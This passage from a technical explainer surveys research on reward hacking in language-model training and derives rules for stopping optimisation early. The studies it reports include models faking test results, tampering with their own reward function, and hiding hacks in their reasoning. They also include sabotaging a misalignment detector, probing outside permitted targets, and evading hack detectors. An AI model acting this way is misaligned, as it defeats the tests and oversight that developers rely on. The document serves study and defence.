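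Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are more useful for deciding whether to optimise. They took four small Qwen models that scored badly on both rewards and trained them on the visible reward with GRPO, which reinforces the better answers within a group. In Boat Race, the two largest models ended with about 22 on the visible reward and about 0 on the hidden one, where completing laps would have earned about 50. The models found the back-and-forth trick immediately, so no attempt in a group ever completed a lap, and the algorithm had nothing better to reinforce. Stopping earlier could not have recovered a good policy, because training never produced one.

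Çağatan and Zhao tried to fix this with prompts that encouraged exploration, which delayed the exploit in the supervisor game but didn't prevent it. Finer-grained credit for individual actions made no difference. Their budget ran out before the largest model finished training on these two games, so its final scores might have been different with full training.

### Why the rates do not compare

The table shows what each of these results counts.

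| Source | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker | Hacking in 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, by model |
| Zhao and colleagues, large programs | Visible tests passed minus hidden tests passed | Average gaps of 43 to 48 points with Claude Code |
| Zhao and colleagues, graphics programs | Faster alone, but no faster in real use | 73.8% of optimisations |
| Çağatan and Zhao | Visible reward and hidden reward | 28.1 against 13.4 for GPT-5-mini in one game |
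| METR | Attempts flagged as cheating | Highest rate among public models on the same agent software |

Even two studies of coding agents can classify the same program differently. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, look for three tricks, such as ending the test program early with a signal that means success. They record a hack only if the code contains one of the tricks and the program passes an easily fooled checker but fails a strict one. Both checkers use the same test inputs, so a program that looks up stored answers passes both. They would therefore not count the lookup-table compiler, the worst hack in the SpecBench study, as a hack.

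*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files as ways to detect reward hacking. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. But the problems were short programming exercises, where a judge can read the whole program. That is harder with a program of 50,000 lines, so hidden tests are more useful there.

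Testers who look for hacks in a model's written reasoning may miss many of them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding that 72% of hacking episodes include an explicit rationale, often one that presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the hacks in two models and nearly all of them in two others.

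### From a published rate to a forecast

A rate from tasks with loopholes becomes a forecast only when the developer knows how common loopholes are in the work at hand:

share of tasks hacked = share of tasks with a loophole × rate of hacking when there is one.

If one in twenty tasks has a loophole, the agent would hack 4 tasks in 10,000 at Gray Swan's lowest rate and 314 at its highest. This calculation relies on the large assumption that the developer's loopholes are about as easy to find and as tempting as those in the test. It also leaves out honest failures, like the database whose parts did not fit together, and those may be the larger problem in long coding tasks.

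Further training can raise the rate of exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that need several tool operations in sequence. An agent can exploit these tasks by skipping verification, inferring the answer from nearby data or tampering with the evaluation functions. Zhao and colleagues cite the study as finding that reinforcement learning after the initial training raised this rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. Measuring only the starting model would therefore have underestimated the rate after training.

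The rise is not inevitable. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports many variations of reinforcement learning in which models learned to hack "very slowly, if at all", unless the researchers prompted them to look for hacks. Some models were also poor at finding exploits when asked. A model that lacks the skill to hack may look safe on a flawed reward that a stronger model would exploit, as Pan and colleagues found when they made their agents larger.

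A developer can learn more by running the agent on the planned tasks and independently checking a sample of the runs. If 300 independent runs contain no hacks, the true rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). A 1% rate would still mean about 100 hacks in 10,000 tasks. The estimate applies only to the version of the agent tested.

### Whether a small hack stays small

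A developer might accept a low rate of trivial hacks if they did no harm beyond the tasks where they occur. Several experiments have tested whether training on minor hacks leads to worse behaviour elsewhere.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a sequence of tasks that began by rewarding them for telling users what they wanted to hear. According to the wiki article *Reward Hacking*, the models later altered checklists to cover up unfinished work and eventually modified their own reward function, which the training had not taught them to do. Further harmlessness training did not significantly reduce the tampering. The models modified their reward function in only a small share of trials, and the researchers had designed the sequence to lead towards that behaviour.

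*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on examples of hacks that did little harm also hacked more on tasks where hacking meant serious harm and evading oversight. The paper calls this "some evidence" and cautions that the models may have recognised that they were in a test.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, studied conditions closer to real training. The researchers first mixed invented documents about ways to fake test results into a model's pretraining data, as 1% of the total. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7, choosing tasks where these tricks would work. Finally, they tested saved copies of the model for behaviour such as blackmail, accepting offers to steal data, and sabotaging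 code.

The model learned to cheat, and its scores for bad behaviour rose on all six tests at about the same time. The researchers counted hacking as having begun once it succeeded in more than 2% of attempts. The scores did not rise in a comparison run on the same tasks with a penalty for hacking, and the invented documents did not raise them by themselves. These results are a reason to take a hacking rate of a few per cent seriously. But training continued past the 2% point, so the experiment doesn't show that a 2% rate is enough to raise the scores.

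The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback helped only partly. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks, so a developer who checked it only by chatting would have concluded that the problem was gone.

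One remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the model's standing instructions during training tell it that exploiting the tests is allowed. Misalignment fell sharply with such instructions and was far higher with strict warnings against hacking. Anthropic's explanation is that a model that cheats despite a prohibition learns to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission removes the association.

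Inoculation prompting doesn't make the programs better. A model that fakes its test results with permission still hands in code that doesn't work, so the developer still needs an independent check and a stopping rule for the task itself. Hu and colleagues trained four models under instructions that ranged from requesting hacks to forbidding them. Forbidding hacks delayed and reduced them but did not prevent them, and the models' reasoning often hid or disguised those that remained. A developer who forbids hacking during training may therefore get fewer hacks, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot and do more damage to the model's other behaviour.

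An agent can also pick up hacks from another agent's code without further training. Hu and colleagues showed several models samples of code from a small model that had learned to hide failing tests with a configuration file. The samples were accepted code from other tasks. After ten samples, Claude Opus 4.7 used a hack in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. On hard tasks, hacking sometimes continued down a chain of agents that saw only one another's work. Having the coding agent or a separate agent review the code reduced the number of hacks delivered, though the separate reviewer also rejected some genuine solutions.

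The source model had first received planted documents about the test software and training on a checker that was easy to fool. When Hu and colleagues left out either the documents or the training, almost nothing spread.

### Hacking outside the experiments

In most experiments on how reward hacking spreads, the researchers supplied knowledge of the hack, the loophole or both. These experiments show how far a hack can spread once an agent has learned it, but they can't show how often that happens in ordinary development.

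METR's results are less contrived because it designed its tasks to measure ability, not to be hackable. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that exploited bugs in its scoring code. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so asking a model whether it would cheat is a poor check. The best-known case of a product that flattered its users too much is OpenAI's GPT-4o after a 2025 update.

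Anthropic's models have also broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Its audits before release had not revealed problems this severe, even though it had published the study of hacking in production training months earlier. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the agent can't solve while staying within its permitted targets. Anthropic says the most worrying behaviour is still hard to identify reliably before release.

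## Stopping when an independent check stops improving

The most direct safeguard is to measure the true reward at intervals during optimisation and to stop when it no longer improves. The procedure has five steps, and the developer completes three of them before the run starts:

1. Choose an independent check.
2. Decide how often to run it and on how many tasks.
3. Write down the result that will end the run.
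4. Save a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, every time the check runs.
5. When a result meets the stopping condition, end the run and go back to the checkpoint with the best score, which is usually not the last one.

### Running the check

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions. The proxy reward was the score that a cheap language model gave each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model from another company graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger model cost 20 times as much, which was too expensive for scoring every training answer but affordable for a periodic check.

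In the largest model's run on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen by about 22 points by step 600. A developer watching only the weaker judge would have kept training in both cases.

The stronger judge can be wrong too, so Yang and colleagues compare the directions of the two judges' curves and ignore the size of the gap between them. A constant bias in one judge would shift its whole curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. A judge whose errors change as the policy changes could still mislead them.

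A check on new tasks with the same scoring is only partly independent. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write programs for an automatic verifier. By the final checkpoint, its reward had reached 0.752 on training tasks but fallen to 0.539 on held-out tasks, which showed that it had overfitted to the training tasks. A trick that fooled the verifier on every task would have raised both rewards, so the held-out tasks would not have exposed it. Hidden tests like SpecBench's are more independent because they change the scoring as well as the tasks.

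How often to check depends on how fast hacking can spread. If it spreads widely within 100 steps, as in most of the hacked runs of Wang and colleagues, a developer who checks every 20 steps has about five chances to notice it, while one who checks every 200 steps may have none. Deng and colleagues found that hacking starts sooner when the model writes more answers per prompt, so a developer who raises that number should also check more often.

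Another option is to stop training at a warning sign of reward hacking, instead of when a quality score stops improving. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping when a hacking detector raised an alarm gave better results, as judged by GPT-4, than training with a penalty on KL divergence. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model as the proxy.) The test used one older model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

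### The shape of the curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted formulas to the rise and fall of a gold score, which stands in for the true reward. The gold-standard reward model that produced this score had 6 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's true reward R to zero. In *best-of-n* selection, the policy writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true reward then followed

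R = d(α − βd).

Under reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β ln d).

The constant α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had about the same α but a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = β exp(α/β − 1).

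With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats. Choosing the best of n answers moves the policy by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, so it reaches the peak at about n = 147.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true reward under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8, when d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that suits one method can't be used for the other.

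The formulas also give the cost of stopping at the wrong place, whatever the values of α and β:

| Distance d, compared with the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain kept | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 75% | 85% |
| One and a half times | 75% | 89% |
| Twice | 0% | 61% |
| Three times | −300% | −30% |

So a developer doesn't have to stop exactly at the peak, but does have to stop near it. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained without a penalty on KL divergence, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The distance d therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so the table can serve as a guide to training time.

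Forecasting the peak from the reinforcement learning formula can help to schedule checks but can't replace them, because small measurement errors change the forecast a lot. Dividing the formula by d gives R/d = α − β ln d, so two early measurements are enough to estimate both constants. Suppose the true reward is measured as 1.00 at d = 1 and 1.45 at d = 2. The formula then puts the peak at a KL divergence of about 21 nats. If the second measurement is wrong by 0.05 in either direction, the forecast could be anywhere from 14 to 35 nats.

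### Later tests of the curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the base policy, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there. Both formulas come from experiments that used a model in place of human judges, so they leave out any difference between what human judges choose and what people really want.

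*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement learning formula on methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward, the formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n curve, and the two fits were about equally good. Applied to the two measurements above, the quadratic predicts a peak at about 5 nats instead of 21.

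The original experiments found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, but Aouad and colleagues give one for a simplified model. In that model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence from the base policy. The gain stops growing once K reaches roughly ln M nats, so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

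They tested this with reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward closely followed √ln M, although ln M itself fitted almost as well. They selected and reweighted sampled answers but did no reinforcement learning, so the rule for K still needs testing in real training runs.

A developer who reaches the peak can also collect new judgements on the current model's answers, train a new reward model and start again. Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked out what this might achieve if α and β stay the same and the distances add up. Each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k, so the total is

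R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. With the numbers above, four rounds would raise the best true reward from 1.8 to 7.2.

Actual gains look much more modest. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports on four rounds of RLHF with a small language model. Repeating the process prevented the collapse seen in a single round at high KL divergence, but for most methods the gains tailed off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The most reliable version kept all the earlier judgements and restarted from the base policy each round, so its distances did not add up across rounds as the formula assumes.

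### A run that continued too long

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an agent that answers questions by searching documents. Its reward was the sum of five terms. The agent earned points for matching the reference answer (a score called F1, from 0 to 1) and for using words found in the retrieved passages. It lost points for making many searches, repeating searches and sending malformed commands.

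Each term counted whether or not the answer was right, so the agent could raise its score by looking diligent. The table of results shows that accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1000, when the training score was still about 0.50. Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy later, to about step 1302. The run collapsed at step 1302, with answers running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1416, which suggests that the reward caused the collapse.

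A rule to stop when accuracy clearly fell would have ended the run by step 1000, about 300 steps before the collapse. But there were only two measurements before that point, so we can't tell where between them accuracy peaked.

Verma then changed the reward to

F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (the other four terms),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. Suppose the other terms add up to 0.4:

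| Answer | F1 | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Partly right | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Right | 1 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

After the change, a wrong answer earns no reward for good habits, and Verma reports that the hacking stopped. The change also cancels the penalties on wrong answers, so an agent that makes thirty searches and gets the answer wrong loses nothing for the searches. It fails if the agent is almost never right, because the other terms then have no effect. In a later comparison, a run without the change did worse but did not collapse, so the change may not fully explain why the hacking stopped.

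### False alarms from repeated checks

A developer who checks often enough will eventually see a bad result by chance. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of signalling a decline when nothing is wrong. Over 20 independent checks, a rule that stops at the first signal would stop 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of sound runs. If the checks share questions, their errors tend to agree and the figure is lower, but still above 5%.

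One remedy is a stricter test. With a 0.25% false alarm rate per check, the rule stops only about 5% of sound runs, but it takes a larger decline to trigger it. Another is to repeat the check on the same checkpoint with fresh questions after any alarm, and to stop only if both results are bad. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, both give a false alarm 0.25% of the time, so the overall risk is again about 5%, and the extra questions are needed only after an alarm. Waiting for the next scheduled check to confirm the alarm has a similar effect, but training continues in the meantime.

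The worst option is to stop at any fall in the score. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. Even if the agent truly improves by one point between checks, its score on a new set of questions will fall 42% of the time.

The number of questions in each check matters as much as the stopping rule. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 samples changed with 500. The fall from 26.8% to 19.9% would be about 2.6 standard errors with 500 fresh questions per check, but only 0.7 with 36, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

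### When the check becomes a target

Going back to the highest-scoring checkpoint also favours lucky scores. If 30 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each answers a different set of 200 questions, the highest score will be about 67% on average. The developer should test the chosen checkpoint once more on questions that weren't used to choose it.

Picking the best of N scores whose random errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ inflates the result by at most σ√(2 ln N). If σ is 3.5 points, the limit is about 9 points for 30 checkpoints and 14 for 3,000. The same kind of square-root limit applies to gains from a proxy, and Aouad and colleagues trace it to Russo and Zou's 2016 work on selection bias.

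The problem gets worse if the developer uses the check to decide what to try next. Someone who adjusts the reward, reruns training and keeps whatever scores better on the check is optimising the check, so it becomes another proxy. Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial solution in *The reusable holdout* (2015). A program holds the test data and compares the score on it with the score on the training data. If the two agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, the program reports only the training score. Otherwise it reports the test score with random noise added. The developer learns little about the test data and can therefore use it to score many more versions before the scores become unreliable.

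That method suits a check that differs from training only in its questions. If the check is expert review and the proxy is a set of tests, the two scores will differ from the start, and almost every query will use up some of the protection. A simpler approach is to divide the check into three parts, with one for regular use during training, one for confirming the chosen checkpoint, and one that goes unused until the developer has finished making changes.

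### Harms missing from the check

A check can be accurate and play no part in the optimisation, yet still not measure what went wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a stronger judge marked answers against a list of criteria during training. Strong judges given the criteria preferred the trained model, but strong judges without them preferred the original. The gains were concentrated in criteria about whether something is present, such as completeness. The stronger judge used by Yang and colleagues also worked from a list of criteria, so it could have missed a similar decline.

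*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures how much a missing rule can matter in a task where the true reward is known exactly. Random errors at a 5% rate made the verifier only about 4 percentage points more likely to prefer the worse of two texts. Leaving out one important rule changed 10% of all its decisions, and an auditor whose own list lacked that rule would not have noticed.

General benchmarks can also miss the harm. Wang and colleagues trained one model to follow instructions, with a bonus for self-praise. On a separate instruction-following test, it scored 23.7, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which another model compares answers, its score rose slightly, from 10.3 before training to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may share the preferences that the model had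 learned to exploit.

The best protection is to combine checks that are likely to fail in different ways, such as hidden tests and people reading a random sample of answers without a checklist. Each extra check adds false alarms, so the developer needs to set a stricter threshold for each one or confirm alarms before acting on them.

### After the stop

The developer can roll back to an earlier checkpoint, repair the reward or remove the unwanted behaviour from the model, and often has to do more than one of these.

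If the model is ready for use, the best checkpoint is the natural choice. If training is to continue, an earlier one may be safer, because a model near the peak may already hack occasionally. Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimised policies were hard to correct, even with a new reward model. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Moving the parameters partway towards their earlier values helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the base policy was more robust, but it discarded earlier progress.

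Repairing the reward doesn't remove the need to stop. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on any one of them. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, this raised the stronger judge's score for their largest model by 7 points on science questions and 2 on medical ones. But the best checkpoints with and without the repair were close, at 69.8% against 67.5% for science and 31.5% against 31.2% for medicine. The repair therefore adds little if the developer stops on time, though it reduces the loss from training too long. Even with the repair, the science score fell by 16 points after its peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

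Another option is to deduct points for each hack that a detector finds. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested what happens when the detector misses some kinds of hack. An 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and the code to test it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier problem. The detector could catch only the replaced tests.

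When Ward and colleagues penalised the hacks that the detector caught, the model stopped replacing tests but learned to remove the rule instead, in about 26% of its answers. The size of the penalty made little difference. So penalising only detected hacks can leave undetected ones common. A detector that feeds into the reward is no longer an independent check, and anyone who relied on this one would have concluded that the model was clean.

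Their alternative, *gradient routing*, uses the detector without changing the reward. They added two sets of new parameters to the model. Unflagged answers updated both sets, but flagged answers updated only one, which the researchers deleted after training. Training gave the model no incentive to evade the detector, because flagged answers weren't penalised. After the deletion, hacking of all kinds fell to nearly zero, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's in a version of the task that offered no way to cheat. When the researchers deleted the same parameters without having routed the updates, about 22% of answers still contained hacks.

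The method must be in place when training begins, so a developer who has already stopped a run must go back to an earlier checkpoint and train again. It also needs a detector that catches some of the hacks. The researchers trained the model at the same time on a second set of tasks that did not allow cheating, and they have tested the method in reinforcement learning only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

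## Stopping from a bound on how wrong the reward can be

An independent check is sometimes too slow or expensive to use during training. Karwowski and colleagues, who ran the small simulated worlds described earlier, derived a stopping rule for that case. The developer must state beforehand how far the proxy could be from the true reward, but does not measure the true reward during training. The rule stops training before the first step that could lower any possible true reward within that distance of the proxy.

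### Policies as points and rewards as directions

The rule treats each policy as a point in a space with one coordinate for each pair of state and action. The coordinates are the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state. An action at step t counts γᵗ times as much as one at the start, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy's total reward is the sum of its coordinates, each weighted by the reward for that pair, so a reward is a direction in the space. Moving a policy in that direction raises the total fastest, and moving it at right angles leaves the total unchanged.

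The points that policies can reach form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and corners. Each corner is a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. The polytope has fewer dimensions than the space around it, because how often an agent enters a state fixes how often it acts there. The part of a reward perpendicular to the polytope doesn't affect how policies compare, and removing it leaves the *projected* reward. Two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when the angle between their projections is zero.

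Suppose a coding agent receives equal numbers of bug reports and feature requests. It fixes a share x of the bugs and merges a share y of the features without review. The possible policies fill the square where x and y are each between 0 and 1. The proxy reward is 2x + y, but the true reward is 2x − y because unreviewed code causes trouble later. The angle between the reward vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 53°.

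Training starts at x = y = 0.5 and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, a method called *steepest ascent*. At first x rises twice as fast as y. When x reaches 1, the edge of the square, only y can still rise.

| Point on the path | Proxy, 2x + y | True reward, 2x − y | Another possible true reward, 0.4x + 2.2y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Edge (1, 0.75) | 2.75 | 1.25 | 2.05 |
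| End (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |

The true reward rises until the path turns, then falls. The last column shows another true reward, also 53° from the proxy but on the other side, which rises along the whole path. A developer who sees only the proxy can't tell the two cases apart.

In a larger polytope, the path hits several faces and may turn at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. Each turn therefore points the path further from the proxy's direction and makes the true reward more likely to fall.

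### The rule

Take any two policies A and B, and write P for a policy's total proxy reward and η for its occupancy measure. Theorem 1 of the paper says that some true reward within an angle θ of the proxy is lower at B than at A if and only if

(P(B) − P(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ × ‖projected proxy‖,

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line length. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of change in the occupancy measure. Dividing it by the size of the projected proxy gives the cosine of the angle φ between the step and the proxy. A true reward can lie up to θ further away on the far side, at φ + θ from the step. If φ + θ exceeds 90°, the step lowers that reward, and φ > 90° − θ is the same condition as cos φ < sin θ.

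Corollary 1 turns this into a stopping rule. The developer computes the gain per unit of distance for each step and stops before the first step where it is below the threshold. Suppose the projected proxy has size 1 and a run has four possible steps:

| Step | Proxy gain per unit of distance | Largest θ at which the step is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 64° |
| 2 | 0.7 | 44° |
| 3 | 0.45 | 27° |
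| 4 | 0.2 | 11.5° |

If θ is 30°, the threshold is 0.5 and training stops after two steps. If θ is 10°, the threshold is 0.17 and training takes all four. The last column helps in judging a finished run. If a developer took all four steps and claims that none could have done harm, they are claiming that the proxy was within 11.5° of the true reward.

Implementations of the rule should follow the corollary, because the inequality in the paper's pseudocode appears to be reversed. The pseudocode continues training while the gain is at or below the threshold. With θ = 30°, the safest of the four values, it would stop before the first step.

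The theorem also applies to policies that are far apart, such as the first and last of a run. If each of the four steps has length 1, the total proxy gain is 2.25 and the first and last policies are at most 4 apart. The gain per unit of distance is then at least 0.56, which is above the 30° threshold. So the final policy can't be worse than the starting one under any true reward within 30°, even though the last two steps may have lowered the true reward from its peak. A developer who only needs to stay above the starting point can therefore train for longer than one who wants to avoid any fall.

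### What the rule saved and what it cost

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grids, trees and randomly generated worlds of up to a few hundred states. They had seen falls in 19.3% of their 30,400 runs, and the rule prevented all of them. The test was favourable because the researchers had created both rewards and could give the rule the exact angle between them.

Exact steepest ascent would have taken too much compute, so the experiments approximated it with two standard ways of varying optimisation pressure, which gave similar results. The table shows how much true reward was lost by stopping early under one of them, which gives the policy a bonus for keeping its choices random and gradually reduces that bonus.

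| Type of world | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% |
| Grid with a favoured path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid beside a cliff | 44% | 44% |

In the random worlds, half the runs lost almost nothing and a minority lost a lot. In a quarter of the cliff runs, the loss was 72% or more. Some runs gained from stopping early, and they tended to gain more where the fall would have been larger. A straight line fitted to the runs that would have had a fall puts the average loss at about 39% for tiny falls and at zero for falls of about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. The fit is loose (R² = 0.23), but it suggests that the rule gives a net benefit only where large falls are likely. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it when avoiding a fall is essential.

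In the coding example with θ = 53°, the rule stops at the edge of the square. If the true reward is 2x − y, this is the best point on the path. If it is 0.4x + 2.2y, stopping there gives up 0.55 of a possible gain of 1.3. The rule also can't reach a policy that isn't on the path. Under 2x − y, the best policy fixes every bug and merges nothing without review. It earns 2, while the best point on the path earns 1.25.

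The paper gives an upper limit on the total shortfall from the best policy. For rewards of size 1, the limit is the diameter of the polytope minus cos θ times the distance travelled. In the coding example, the limit is 2.4 but the actual shortfall is 0.75, so the limit is too loose to use for planning.

### Maximising the worst case

Instead of stopping on the way to a high proxy score, the developer can train the agent on a different objective. Let a be how far a policy lies in the proxy's direction from some reference point, and b how far it lies sideways. If both rewards have size 1, the lowest true reward that any reward within θ could give is a cos θ − b sin θ. Dividing by cos θ gives the objective in Proposition 4 of the paper:

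a − b tan θ.

The agent receives the proxy reward minus a penalty for sideways movement. The penalty per unit of movement rises from 0.18 at θ = 10° to 0.58 at 30° and 5.7 at 80°. Measured from the starting policy of the coding example, the edge point has a = 0.56 and b = 0, and the end point has a = 0.67 and b = 0.22. With θ = 53°, the edge scores 0.56 and the end 0.37, so the edge is better under the objective, and the stopping rule also selects it. With θ = 20°, the end scores higher, at 0.59, and the stopping rule would also have let training continue. The objective has no misleading local peaks within the polytope, but this doesn't carry over to the parameters of a neural network, where ordinary training can still get stuck.

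The two methods can stop at different points. According to Corollary 1, the point where the rule stops has the best worst case on the whole path, but this does not hold in general. Suppose that in the four-step example the first two steps veer from the proxy in one direction and the third veers at right angles to that. With θ = 30° the rule still stops after two steps, when the gain in true reward is at least 0.81, although after the third step it would be at least 1.05. The third step lowers some possible true rewards, but only ones that had already gained more than the minimum. Because the rule guarantees that no step lowers the true reward, it can stop earlier than a developer who cares only about the final result would want.

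### Estimating the angle

Everything depends on θ, and the threshold rises quickly as the proxy gets worse. The cosine of the angle works much like a correlation between the two rewards:

| Cosine of the angle | θ | Threshold, sin θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 66° | 0.92 |

At a cosine of 0.4, training must stop as soon as the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below 92% of its maximum, which could happen at the first turn.

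A developer also cannot assume that the angle θ is small. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all pairs of reward functions fall about halfway along a scale from equivalent to opposite. The developer therefore needs evidence that θ is small, either from how they built the proxy or from expert judgements of the true reward.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of measures that Karwowski and colleagues suggest for this purpose. The method removes the parts of each reward that do not affect the ranking of policies, scales what is left to a standard size, and measures the distance between the results. In small random worlds where this distance could be computed exactly, it had a correlation of about 0.86 with the true reward lost by optimising the wrong reward.

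Estimating the distance from samples worked less well. In a simulated robot-arm task, one test compared a reward with a disguised version of itself that ranks all policies the same way. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of 53°. A developer relying on this estimate would have stopped optimising almost at once, even though the proxy was perfect. For two exactly opposite rewards, the estimate was 1.7 instead of 2, or about 117° instead of 180°. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, so they are more useful for choosing between proxies than for setting θ.

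If θ is set too large, the rule stops training too early but still prevents the true reward from falling. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if θ is set too small, the result can be as bad as training without the rule. Suppose the developer in the coding example believes that θ is 20°. The gain along the edge, 0.45, is above the threshold of 0.34, so training runs to the end and the true reward falls from 1.25 to 1. The developer gets no warning, because the rule uses only the proxy and the assumed angle.

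An estimate of θ is most likely to be wrong if it comes from ordinary behaviour. When Karwowski and colleagues summarised their paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, one commenter objected that Goodhart's law is mainly about proxies that fail completely in new situations, not ones that are slightly wrong everywhere. The commenter gave the example of Soviet factories that were rewarded for the number of nails they made and produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

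The theorem covers such failures only if θ accounts for them. Suppose a world has 1,000 state-action pairs, and on 999 of them the proxy and true reward are equal, at either +1 or −1. The last pair is a hack that the proxy scores at +1 and the true reward at −30. Ignoring the projection, the angle between the two rewards is 45°. A developer who compares them only on the 999 ordinary pairs will estimate 0° and never stop.

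### Using the rule to decide when to ask for more information

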